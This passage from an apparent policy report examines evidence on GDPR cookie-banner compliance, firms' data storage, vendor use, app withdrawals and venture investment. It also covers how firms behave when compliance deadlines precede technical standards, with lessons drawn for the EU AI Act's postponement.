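| September 2019 | 680 banners on popular UK sites | Rejecting takes no more clicks than accepting | 12.6% |
| September 2024 | The same 2,479 sites | Reject option on any screen | 30.7% |
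| Published 2025 | 169,901 banners in 31 countries | Reject option on the first screen | 45% |

In the last two rows, the stricter test surprisingly gives the higher share, probably because the samples differ. Every site that Dimova and colleagues followed already had a banner in 2018, and some owners may not have changed theirs since. The archives also recorded the pages from the US, and the method missed about half of all banners. The 2025 survey includes newer banners and many more sites, so its figure, a little under half, is the better estimate of what people in Europe now see.

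In the 2025 survey, only 15% of cookie banners gave accepting and rejecting cookies similar prominence, left optional boxes empty and let visitors choose between purposes. The exact figure depends on the threshold the researchers set, because they judged prominence with their own formula for colour, contrast and borders. Danish sites had the most reject buttons, on 72% of banners, but only 17% of Danish banners met all these conditions. More than a quarter of the reject buttons had a label like "accept only necessary cookies".

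As regulators objected to one design after another, firms did the minimum, fixing what the regulator had named and keeping the rest. Pre-ticked boxes, the design with the clearest ruling against it, have almost disappeared. Nouwens and colleagues found them on under 3% of banners in the 2025 survey, and *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found them on under 2% in 2024. The 2019 figure was 56%, but that count included boxes on later screens, so the real fall was smaller than it appears. Some publishers have adopted a newer design that makes visitors either accept tracking or pay. It appears on about 2% of banners in Germany and hardly anywhere else.

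### The companies that sell the banners

Most publishers don't build their own consent banner. Vendors supplied at least 67% of the banners in the 2025 survey, and three of them (Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust) had more than a third of that market. A vendor's default layout applies the vendor's reading of "freely given" to thousands of sites whose owners may never have thought about what the term means.

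In the 2025 survey, 65% of Shopify's banners met the minimum, compared with 41% of OneTrust's, 17% of Usercentrics', 8% of CookieYes's and 4% of Osano's. The choice of vendor accounted for about 18% of the variation in compliance between sites, and the existence of official guidance for less than 1%. Nouwens and colleagues also cite 2022 research that found that vendors' default designs often had no reject button or a less prominent one, and that vendors advertised their ability to raise consent rates. The vendors sell customers both the legal cover and the high number of clicks on "accept" that they want. Waldman described much the same business after interviewing compliance software companies.

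Dimova and colleagues think vendors matter much less. In their data, reject buttons spread at a similar pace on sites with and without a vendor's banner, and no major vendor moved all its customers to a compliant design after the French decision. They point instead to pressure on website owners. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, wrote to the owners of 500 websites that used OneTrust banners before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% of them had fixed the problem. The share of all OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

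The two findings are compatible. The vendor's default may decide what a site starts with, and the owner may change it only when somebody complains. But neither study can show how much vendors affect compliance. Careful firms may choose careful vendors. An online shop that uses Shopify also earns its money from sales, so it probably loses less money than a newspaper does when visitors refuse advertising cookies. Dimova and colleagues say that if vendors drove compliance, something like 90% of sites would have added the button, but vendors could have a large influence even if far fewer sites had added it.

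### Did clarity or enforcement do more?

Clear wording alone was not enough to make firms comply. The GDPR explicitly ruled out pre-ticked boxes from the start, but sixteen months later more than half of the British banners in the 2020 study still had them. This is a reason to doubt that harmonised standards will change what AI companies do without inspections.

The French data suggest the same. Dimova and colleagues saw no comparable jump in reject buttons after CNIL's recommendation or after its deadline in March 2021. After the decisions against Google and Meta, they counted 16% more compliant French sites by March 2022 and a further 22% by September. However, their French sample contains only 81 sites, so changes at a few of them could shift these figures a lot.

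In comparisons between countries, compliance seems to be more closely associated with regulators' guidance than with enforcement. Dimova and colleagues found that, across 23 countries, the share of sites with a reject option correlated at 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidance and at 0.42 with its number of cookie cases. In the 2025 survey by Nouwens and colleagues, guidance was associated with a compliance rate 2.8 percentage points higher, while fines made no detectable difference.

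These comparisons probably understate the effect of fines, because a fine in one country can change banners in another. Google redesigned its banner for the whole EU after a French decision, and publishers in Slovakia could read about the fine too. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases and no guidance, yet 43% of its sites in the archive sample had a reject option by 2024. Nouwens and colleagues warn against concluding that fines don't work, partly because no complete record of them exists. Regulators that publish guidance may also work in countries where people already cared more about privacy.

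Studies that follow the same sites over time give a clearer answer. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) took monthly snapshots of 2,400 websites and found that "reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common after enforcement, with no sign that the rise had begun earlier. A few of its published percentages don't quite match its counts, so it deserves less weight than the British evidence.

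In Britain, the data protection regulator, the ICO, tested the 1,000 most popular websites. It checked whether a site stored advertising cookies before the visitor had chosen, whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site placed any without consent. The ICO (2025) reported that 415 sites passed without intervention. Another 564 failed at first and passed after the ICO wrote to them, opened an investigation or, in 17 cases, issued a preliminary enforcement notice. The remaining 21 were still failing. Thus 96% of the sites that had failed changed their practices once the regulator contacted them, although the guidance on reject buttons had been public for years.

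Enforcement therefore seems to have improved compliance more than clarity did, but the studies can't fully separate the two. The ICO had no comparison group of failing sites that it left alone, and some of the sites it wrote to might have improved anyway. In its letters, the ICO also told each owner exactly what was wrong, as Google had learned from the French decision. A fine or letter that identifies a particular design is both a threat and specific guidance. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, it raises the chance of a penalty and also narrows the range in which the legal limit might lie.

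The ICO says in *Our action on cookies gives 40 million people greater control online* that it has also worked with trade bodies and consent-software vendors to change the options on their banners. If vendors' defaults matter as much as the 2025 survey suggests, changing a few of them could affect far more sites than writing to individual owners.

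## Did the GDPR make firms invest in protecting personal data?

Under the GDPR, firms in the EU held less data than they otherwise would have, but it is much less clear whether they also kept it more securely. A company can fix its cookie banner without changing what it does with the data it collects, so researchers have studied how much data firms store, which outside companies they share it with and which products they stopped offering.

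Holding less data isn't always a gain. A shop that deletes old customers' addresses has less for a thief to steal, but if it also deletes sales records that it needed for planning and could lawfully keep, it has overcomplied. A US newspaper that blocks European readers, as the *Los Angeles Times* did in 2018, has withdrawn from the European market and can go on treating its other readers' data as before.

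### Less data in the cloud

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used customer records from one of the largest cloud providers to compare about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones, from July 2015 to March 2020. They adjusted for differences in industry and in how heavily firms used the cloud.

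The two groups followed similar trends until May 2018. After that, the EU firms' storage fell relative to the US firms', by 13% in the first year and 26% in the second. Their use of computing power, also relative to the US firms', fell by 8% and then 15%. (These are the paper's percentages, which are unconverted logarithmic estimates. An exact conversion gives second-year falls of 23% for storage and 14% for computing power.) The EU firms' storage may still have grown, only more slowly than the US firms', so they did not necessarily delete anything. They also don't seem to have moved their data elsewhere, because the results were similar for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which seldom have their own servers.

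The cloud study is the best evidence that the GDPR changed more than firms' documents, because outsiders can't see how much data a company stores, so a firm that cared only about appearances had little reason to store less. But the records don't show which data was personal or what firms did with it. Demirer and colleagues doubt that firms just deleted files they never used, because computing fell as well. Some firms may therefore have given up useful work, such as sales forecasts. Others may have profiled their customers less, which was the law's aim.

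Manufacturers reduced their data storage most, by 40% in the second year, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other service firms. That is odd if the aim was to protect consumers, since a typical manufacturer probably holds less information about them than a software company does. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have needed the data less, or had simpler data systems and found it easiest to cut back. If they cut back because it was easiest, some of the reduction was probably overcompliance.

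The researchers also estimated that firms behaved, on average, as if storing data had become 22% more expensive. This figure combines the cost of security, record-keeping and expected penalties, so a firm that spent heavily on encryption and a firm that only feared fines could look the same. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so the estimated rise in running costs was only 0.6% for software firms and less than 0.2% for manufacturers and other service firms. That rise still came to about €18 billion a year across the industries studied, not counting fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary.

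### Budgets, officers and breaches

Most of the direct evidence on spending comes from surveys. Demirer and colleagues cite three that put the average cost of complying with the GDPR at $3 million, $5.5 million and $13.2 million, and another that put it at $70 million for the largest firms. The surveys covered different mixes of firms, which explains some of the differences between their estimates. Staff accounted for between a fifth and a half of the cost, followed by technology, consultants and training. These figures combine spending on data protection, such as paying an engineer to encrypt a database, with spending on paperwork, such as paying a lawyer to rewrite the privacy policy.

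Appointments of data protection officers have the same problem. The International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated in 2019 that about 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered one, but the interviews by Bamberger and Mulligan and by Waldman suggest that a privacy officer's influence varies widely between companies.

In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2019*, about 30% of businesses said they had changed their cyber security policies or processes because of the GDPR. Of these, 60% had written new policies, while far fewer mentioned technical changes such as new firewall settings. New policies may improve security if staff follow them, but they are the cheapest change to make and the easiest to show an inspector.

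Breach figures are hard to interpret. The GDPR requires firms to notify the authorities of many breaches, so the number of reports could rise even while security improved. In the British survey, the share of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the past year fell from 43% in 2018 to 32% in 2019. Security may have improved, or firms may have become less willing to admit breaches after the fines went up. A convincing study would need a count of breaches that didn't depend on firms reporting them, and a comparison group of firms not covered by the GDPR.

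### Websites dropped vendors, then took them back

Most websites use outside companies (vendors) to sell advertising, count visitors or play videos. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly, so researchers can detect the vendors by loading the page. The browser often also sends the vendor a code that identifies the visitor. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) scanned 27,303 popular websites for vendors, connecting through France so that the sites would treat them as European visitors. They scanned the sites once just before the GDPR began to apply and 13 more times by early December 2018.

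Within a week of the GDPR deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and about three quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline. By December the average was back to its old level. The number of advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24% and was still 6% below its starting level at the end of the year.

The short-run fall is more reliable than the recovery, because the study had no comparison group of websites unaffected by the GDPR. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline. If that growth had continued, sites would have used about 15 vendors on average by December, so the law may have had a small lasting effect. Site owners may also have become less cautious once they saw that regulators weren't fining anyone. The first fines for unlawful cookie practices under the GDPR came in December 2020,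 when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

Johnson and colleagues also found a pattern that looks like overcompliance. Sites with a small share of European visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. They also dropped more than sites with no European visitors, which the law doesn't cover. The researchers suggest that this pattern arises because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, while a site that earns little in Europe loses little by dropping vendors for its visitors there.

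For most websites, the percentage of worldwide turnover wouldn't have affected the maximum fine, because it raises the cap above €20 million only when turnover exceeds €500 million. But the explanation still works, because a flat €20 million cap is also unrelated to what a site earns in Europe. It also fits Calfee and Craswell's analysis of fixed fines, in which a firm with little to gain from extra risk stays well within the legal limit.

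Some sites blocked European visitors altogether. Johnson and colleagues found that this explained little of the change in vendor use, so it was probably uncommon among popular sites.

### Changes where the law didn't apply

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. A year of data from before the deadline let them separate a sudden change from the existing trend. They grouped the sites by the location of their owners and audiences. The table shows the immediate change in the number of outside web domains that a site contacted.

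| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside domains | Domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The total number of outside domains soon resumed its earlier growth, but the number that set cookies stayed lower where the law applied. Cookies usually identify a person, so this is closer to real protection than a fall in all outside services would be. Vendors that stated in their privacy policies that they collected personal data also lost about 6% of their requests relative to other vendors, which suggests that sites were choosing what to cut. The cookie figures fell again from October 2018, but by then Apple and Mozilla had released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies, so the later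 fall may have had little to do with the GDPR.

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because nobody required those sites to change anything, although the effect was small and temporary. Some owners may have used the same vendors and settings for all their websites. Others may not have known they were exempt. A foreign site is covered if it "targets" people in the EU, and European regulators did not clarify that word until November 2018. The researchers also had to infer each site's audience from its language, web address and traffic, so they may have misclassified some sites.

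### Apps that left the store

At first sight, withdrawal seems to have been much more common among mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47%. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

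In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns argue that Google removed many of the missing apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to support newer versions of its software, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop that spring.

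The reply is convincing about the apps that left. The original study's comparison between countries also gives little support to the GDPR explanation. In the year after the deadline, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in each of six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that the GDPR affected developers everywhere. That is possible, but if so, the comparison can't show what the law did.

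The evidence on new apps is stronger, because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But the decline began in 2017 on both platforms, and developers may have launched fewer apps for other reasons, such as a crowded market.

The clearest evidence of withdrawal comes from Janßen and colleagues' October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer had removed several small apps to reduce the risk, citing the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect.

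Some of these withdrawals probably protected people, since an app that no longer exists can't collect their data. But only about half the apps in the Play Store data requested any permission that the researchers considered sensitive, and removing a harmless app because the rules are confusing doesn't protect anyone.

### Fewer investors for European start-ups

Investors also became more cautious. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), compared venture investment in EU technology firms with investment in the US and the rest of the world. After the law took effect in May 2018, EU firms made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. New firms, firms that worked with data and firms that sold to consumers lost the most. The effect was much smaller in the two years between the law's adoption and the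 date it took effect. According to AdExchanger, a trade publication, the relative fall in investment was 36%.

This figure probably overstates what start-ups as a whole lost. If an investor put money into an American firm instead of a European one, the European total fell and the American total rose, so the gap grew by twice the amount that moved. European start-ups lost the money whether or not it went to American ones.

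Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that after the GDPR, established US investors less often led a group of investors in a European deal or funded one alone. Lead investors were also based closer to the firms they funded. The lead investor usually does most of the work of judging a start-up, and legal risk may be easier to judge from nearby.

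Investors may have been right to expect lower profits. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* cites a study of websites that used Adobe's analytics, which recorded 12% fewer page views and 12% less online sales revenue after the law took effect. Some of the drop in page views may come from people who still visited the sites but refused to let Adobe record their visits. None of the investment research measures whether the start-ups that got funding treated personal data better.

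### Why large firms coped better

Large firms can spread the cost of a lawyer or a data protection officer over more sales. Demirer and colleagues found that the implied rise in the cost of data was smaller for firms with more employees, even after excluding multinationals, which include most of the largest companies. Firms that deal directly with consumers are also better placed than advertising companies that people have never heard of, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview.

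The GDPR also changed how websites chose vendors. A site can share responsibility for a vendor's violation, so it has a reason to prefer a vendor that looks safe. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Hardly any consent banners listed vendors where visitors would see them, so this result did not come from visitors preferring familiar names when giving consent. Market concentration also rose by about the same amount on sites with and without consent tools.

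Economists often measure market concentration with an index that adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Johnson and colleagues measured a vendor's share by the number of websites using it, and treated Google's products as separate vendors. The index rose 17% in the week after the deadline, from 146 to 171. Without the products of Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6%. Both companies also lost websites, but proportionally fewer than their competitors did. By the end of 2018 the index was back to its old level overall, though it was still 6% higher in advertising.

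Peukert and colleagues also found that Google gained market share, but only from 29.7% to about 30%. Johnson and colleagues found that Google's combined share rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. The difference may come from where the researchers loaded the pages. Peukert and colleagues relied mainly on a crawler in California, which would have missed changes that websites made only for European visitors.

### What carries over to AI developers

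AI developers with few European customers will probably overcomply, as websites with few European visitors did. The preference for large vendors may also carry over, because a hospital or bank that is unsure what the AI Act requires has a reason to buy from a company that can supply extensive documentation and survive a lawsuit, whether or not its system is the safest available. Since the websites later relapsed, a measurement of compliance taken just after an AI Act deadline could differ considerably from one taken six months later.

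The comparison with the GDPR is much weaker when it comes to enforcing the rules for the most advanced models. The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, and in a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Demirer and colleagues counted 1,730 published fines, a quarter of them under €2,000. The owner of an ordinary website could reasonably assume that nobody would check it. The duties on frontier models apply to a few dozen firms at most, and the AI Office can question each of them individually. But if the AI Office is too cautious, no second authority can step in. Under the GDPR, the French regulator was able to fine Google even though the company's European headquarters are in Ireland.

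The harms differ too. A firm that stores a quarter less personal data has probably reduced the harm it could do, even if it never worked out what "appropriate" security means. A frontier developer has no such simple way to be safer, because it could release a quarter fewer models and still cause a disaster with one whose dangerous capability it missed in testing. Data breaches are also common enough for firms and regulators to learn from them, whereas they might get their first useful evidence about AI catastrophes only after one has happened.

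The GDPR is a better guide to the AI Act's high-risk duties. Like the GDPR, these will apply to many companies, national authorities will do much of the enforcement, and the harm from, for example, a biased hiring program will be spread over many people. But the maximum fines for small firms are much lower under the AI Act. If the developer of the CV program has an annual turnover of €5 million, the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million, four times its turnover. The AI Act caps the developer's fine for breaching the high-risk duties at 3% of turnover, or €150,000. The developer therefore has less reason to withdraw its product for fear of a fine, but also less reason to spend money on making it safer.

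## What do firms do when the deadline arrives before the technical standard?

A firm that can't tell what a duty requires may wait until someone explains it. The AI Act's high-risk duties start applying to hiring software in December 2027, but no harmonised standard on accuracy exists yet. A developer that waits for the standard avoids building a compliance system it may later have to rebuild, but it may not be ready when the duties begin.

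### When waiting is cheaper

Suppose a compliance system costs a large software company €10 million. The company sees a 40% chance that the later standard will force a €6 million rebuild, so building now costs €12.4 million on average. If it waits for the standard, it builds only once, for €10 million, but it may lose another €5 million in fines and sales for being late.

Let q be the chance that lawmakers postpone the deadline for long enough that the company can apply the standard first. In millions of euros, waiting then costs on average

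10 + 5(1 − q).

Waiting costs less than the €12.4 million cost of building once the chance of postponement, q, is above 52%. At a 30% chance, waiting costs €13.5 million, so the company should build. At 70%, waiting costs €11.5 million, so the company should wait.

Whether waiting is cheaper depends heavily on enforcement. If the company has an even chance of having to pay, the expected penalty falls to €2.5 million, and waiting is cheaper once the chance of postponement exceeds 4%. With an expected penalty below €2.4 million, waiting is cheaper even if the deadline is certain to hold. Spending the €10 million sixteen months later also saves about €1 million if capital costs the company 8% a year, and this lowers the 52% threshold to about 44%.

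The company can also do part of the work now. Some tasks are useful under almost any standard, such as listing its AI systems, keeping records and deciding who handles complaints. Suppose these tasks cost €4 million of the €10 million, and doing them early cuts the penalty for lateness from €5 million to €3 million. Ignoring interest, doing this part now is never worse than delaying all of the work, and it is better than building everything now if the chance of postponement exceeds 20%. A company with policies and inventories but no accuracy tests may therefore be preparing sensibly, even though its preparation looks much like symbolic compliance from outside.

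### How one postponement makes the next more likely

A company has to guess how lawmakers will behave. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to be strict, postponing a deadline 10% of the time, or lenient, postponing it 80% of the time. The chance of a first postponement is then 45%, so the company prepares to comply. If lawmakers postpone, the company should think they are 89% likely to be lenient. The chance of another postponement rises to 72%, so the company should wait next time. After a second postponement, the chance of a third is 79%.

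The postponement also leaves a company that built on time worse off than a competitor that waited. The competitor spends €10 million and pays no penalty. The company spends €12.4 million on average, most of it sooner. Including interest, the competitor is about €3.4 million better off.

Each firm that waits can also make a postponement more likely, which makes waiting safer for the others. If most firms wait, few are ready as the deadline approaches, and the authorities must either enforce it and disrupt the market or move the deadline.

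This spiral can stop if the standards appear during the extra time, because lawmakers then lose their best reason for another delay. But they may find it harder to convince firms that there won't be one. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause in the AI Act, and four months later the Commission proposed one.

### Four earlier deadlines

Firms have faced a similar choice under at least four other EU rules.

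| Rule | What was missing | Original date | Final date | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Outside assessors and many harmonised standards | May 2020 for the new rules; May 2024 for devices with old certificates | May 2021 for the new rules; December 2027 or 2028 for devices with old certificates, depending on risk | 1,990 new certificates by October 2022 |
| Cybersecurity of radio equipment | Harmonised standard EN 18031 | August 2024 | August 2025 | Standard available six months before the final date |
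| Strong customer authentication | Working systems at banks and shops | September 2019 | December 2020 in the EU; March 2022 in the UK | 60% of online card payments non-compliant in late 2020 |
| GDPR certification | Approved schemes and accredited certifiers | May 2018 | Never postponed | First certifier accredited in October 2022 |

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required manufacturers of many devices to get new certificates from notified bodies, the kind of outside assessor that the AI Act also uses. There were too few of these assessors. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from their association, Team-NB, counts 18 in 2020 and 42 in 2023. Standards were also late. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, notes that the sector turned to "state-of-the-art" standards that the Commission had not yet harmonised.

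Medical device manufacturers were far from ready when lawmakers agreed the 2023 extension. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The consultancy Emergo by UL puts the number of valid product certificates under the old rules at about 21,376. The counts aren't directly comparable, because one application can lead to several certificates, but the gap is large.

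To use the extension and keep selling a device under its old certificate, a manufacturer had to apply for a new one by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with an assessor by 26 September. Manufacturers filed 5,563 applications between the end of February and the end of June 2024, compared with 2,578 in the previous four months and 2,050 in the next four. The extension gave more time only to firms that had started, whereas the AI Act's postponement helped every provider equally, including those that had done nothing.

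The shortage of assessors explains only part of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that, in a Commission survey published in August 2025, manufacturers' own part of the work took up 58% of the time needed for certification. Incomplete applications accounted for 39% of refusals. Some manufacturers may have had good reasons, such as unfinished clinical studies, but others probably waited too long to begin.

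Some devices also left the market. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. EY attributed the reductions to the complexity of the rules, so more time alone may not have kept those products on the market.

Online payments best show when firms act, because someone measured firms' conduct before and after the deadline. The rules required strong customer authentication, which means confirming a payment in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code on a phone. The technical standards already existed, but many banks and shops had not built the systems. The European Banking Authority (EBA) let national authorities delay enforcement, at first with no common end date and then until 31 December 2020.

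EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) gives figures for the median country:

| | June 2020 | December 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards able to use authentication | 62% | 91% | 98% |
| Shops able to use it | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Card payments that broke the rules | 73% | 60% | 11% |

Banks and shops had mostly built the systems by December, but they did not use them fully until authorities could enforce the rules. They had a commercial reason to wait, because a shop that asks for an extra code before its competitors do will lose some customers at the checkout. In EuroCommerce's *Measuring the impact on Strong Customer Authentication in Europe* (2021), a letter to the EBA, retailers complained of a significant increase in failed payments.

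Part of the improvement came from exempting payments that were small or unlikely to be fraudulent. The median share of payments that card issuers exempted rose from 6% in late 2020 to 31% in April 2021, while the share for which they requested authentication rose only from 16% to 28%. The rules allow these exemptions, but the EBA warns that some firms reported them inaccurately.

Britain postponed enforcement of strong customer authentication three times. The financial regulator, the FCA, first moved it from September 2019 to March 2021, giving "a lack of preparedness" as one reason, according to Computer Weekly. The FCA then added six months because of the pandemic (*Strong customer authentication and coronavirus*) and another six because of "ongoing challenges facing the industry" (*Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication*). The first and third extensions fit the idea that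 unprepared firms can bring about a postponement, but the pandemic extension might have happened even if firms had been ready.

The radio equipment rules are the closest parallel to the AI Act because they also lacked a harmonised standard. They require many internet-connected devices to protect networks, personal data and users' money. In August 2022 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by September 2023. The two bodies asked for at least nine more months, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2023) postponed the duties by a year. The security industry association Euralarm had warned that the original date would keep many products off the market, as Euro Security's *Euralarm calls for postponement of the applicability date of the RED DA* (2023) reported.

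In the Commission's consultation on the delay, some respondents objected that certain laboratories were already prepared. The Commission answered that manufacturers could still comply early, but a manufacturer that did so paid for compliance before its competitors and gained no legal advantage over them.

The European Commission (2025) cited EN 18031 in the Official Journal that January, with restrictions. For example, a manufacturer gets no presumption of conformity for a device that can be used without a password. Without a usable standard, a manufacturer had to pay for an outside assessment, and Smith says nearly all manufacturers had planned for one. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *Cybersecurity* (2025), the Commission intends to repeal the radio rules because the broader Cyber Resilience Act covers the same ground. That law applies fully from December 2027, so manufacturers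 will have used the radio rules for less than two and a half years.

The GDPR lets an organisation hire an accredited certifier to confirm that it handles data properly, but lawmakers did not postpone the law until certifiers were available. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, accredited the first such certifier in Europe more than four years after the GDPR began to apply (CNPD, *Certification in the field of data protection*, 2022). According to EY, whose Luxembourg affiliate became that certifier, the CNPD first consulted on its certification scheme in 2018 and adopted it in May 2022.

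The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) says organisations were still complaining that approval of certification schemes was slow and complex. *GDPR certification* (2026), a factsheet from the EDPB, the EU's central privacy body, still explains why an organisation might want a certificate. It gives no figures on uptake, which may well be low.

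Meanwhile, firms used other standards, such as ISO 27001 on information security and ISO 27701 on privacy. The European's *UK organisations still falling short on GDPR compliance, benchmark report finds* describes data on more than 60 organisations from GRC Solutions, a compliance company. Technology companies did best, which GRC Solutions partly attributes to their wide use of these two standards. Firms that already took privacy seriously may have been more likely to adopt the standards, so the comparison can't show how much the standards helped.

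GDPR certification was voluntary and brought no presumption of conformity, so its absence mattered less than the absence of AI standards does. But the GDPR took effect without it, and firms found substitutes to show their customers.

### What companies did during the AI Act delay

There is little direct evidence on whether companies paused their AI Act work after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased to have more time, but they may have kept working anyway.

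The most useful figures come from Ethisphere, a company that advises on corporate ethics programmes. It surveyed 134 organisations, most of them large and multinational, in June and July 2026, as the postponement was becoming law. It asked how their ethics and compliance teams used AI:

- 85% had a written AI policy and 78% had a list of approved tools.
- 32% monitored or audited the use of AI tools.
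- 15% required staff to document AI-assisted work.
- 11% felt "very prepared" to answer questions from a regulator, an auditor or a board member, and almost a quarter felt unprepared.

This is roughly what the waiting model predicts, since a policy costs little and is useful under any standard, while monitoring costs more and may need changing later. But the organisations might have had the same gaps without any delay, and Ethisphere didn't survey them before November 2025. It also asked about AI that compliance teams use, not AI products that companies sell, so developers' accuracy tests could be better or worse than these results suggest.

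Only 2% of respondents named regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle to responsible AI adoption. They worried much more about mistakes and exposing confidential data. This gives reason to doubt that vague law holds back AI use in these teams, though the question did not cover spending on compliance.

Customers may give AI companies a stronger reason to continue. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many vendors from outside the EU will first have to show evidence of compliance to a business customer. Suppose €3 million of the €5 million penalty in the example comes from customers who refuse to buy without such evidence, regardless of the legal deadline. Waiting then costs at least €13 million, so building now is cheaper even if a postponement is certain. Sharma runs a company in this field and is predicting more than measuring, but hospitals and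 banks that buy AI have their own reasons to ask for documents.

A vendor can often satisfy such a customer with a substitute. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were both certified by January 2025, well before the Commission proposed the delay. The standard covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, so the work carries over to much of what EN 18286 requires. However, complying with it doesn't create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. It also lets an organisation set many of its own objectives, so, like EN 18286, it doesn't specify how accurate a CV program has to be.

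Waiting also makes sense only if the standards come in time. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), from the Danish national standards body, Danish Standards, reported in July that drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation. Consultations on bias and data quality were to follow in September. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its consultation, in October 2025, to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the Commission would cite the standards on bias and data quality around September 2027, and a developer of hiring software would have about three months to apply them. The committees may be faster this time, since they can now skip the final vote on a draft, but resolving a few difficult comments could use up those three months.

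### Was the postponement justified?

Supporters of the postponement had a strong practical case, since the standards and some of the national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes broad support from business groups. SME United, which represents small firms, argued that its members needed standards and practical guidance before the duties began.

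The Commission estimated that moving the dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The estimate leaves out the harm to people whom a badly tested system rejects for a job or a loan during the extra sixteen months. Lawmakers voted without an estimate of that harm, which may be small or large.

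The payments case gives a rough idea of what delay can cost. Card issuers reported that the share of card spending that went to fraudsters halved, from 0.12% in June 2020 to 0.06% in April 2021. Half of that fall came before the grace period ended, while most payments still broke the rules, so authentication can't fully explain it. The EBA says only that authentication may have caused the reduction. Even so, customers probably lost some money to fraud that earlier enforcement would have prevented.

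BEUC, the European consumer organisation, opposed the AI Act delay, and many civil society groups had opposed reopening the Act at all. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) also criticises the amendment, but thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If Raposo is right that the duties are excessive, better standards won't make them worthwhile, and companies will have another reason to lobby for postponement in 2027.

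Lawmakers also had to choose between a fixed date and one linked to the standards. The Commission had proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready, and no later than December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they would start twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a year after the standards. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates, which lawmakers chose.

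If the deadline is linked to the publication of the standards, firms don't have to comply before they know how. But this also gives many members of the committees that write the standards a reason to delay, because they work for firms that will have to follow them. A fixed deadline removes that incentive, but firms must again guess whether lawmakers will enforce it without standards.

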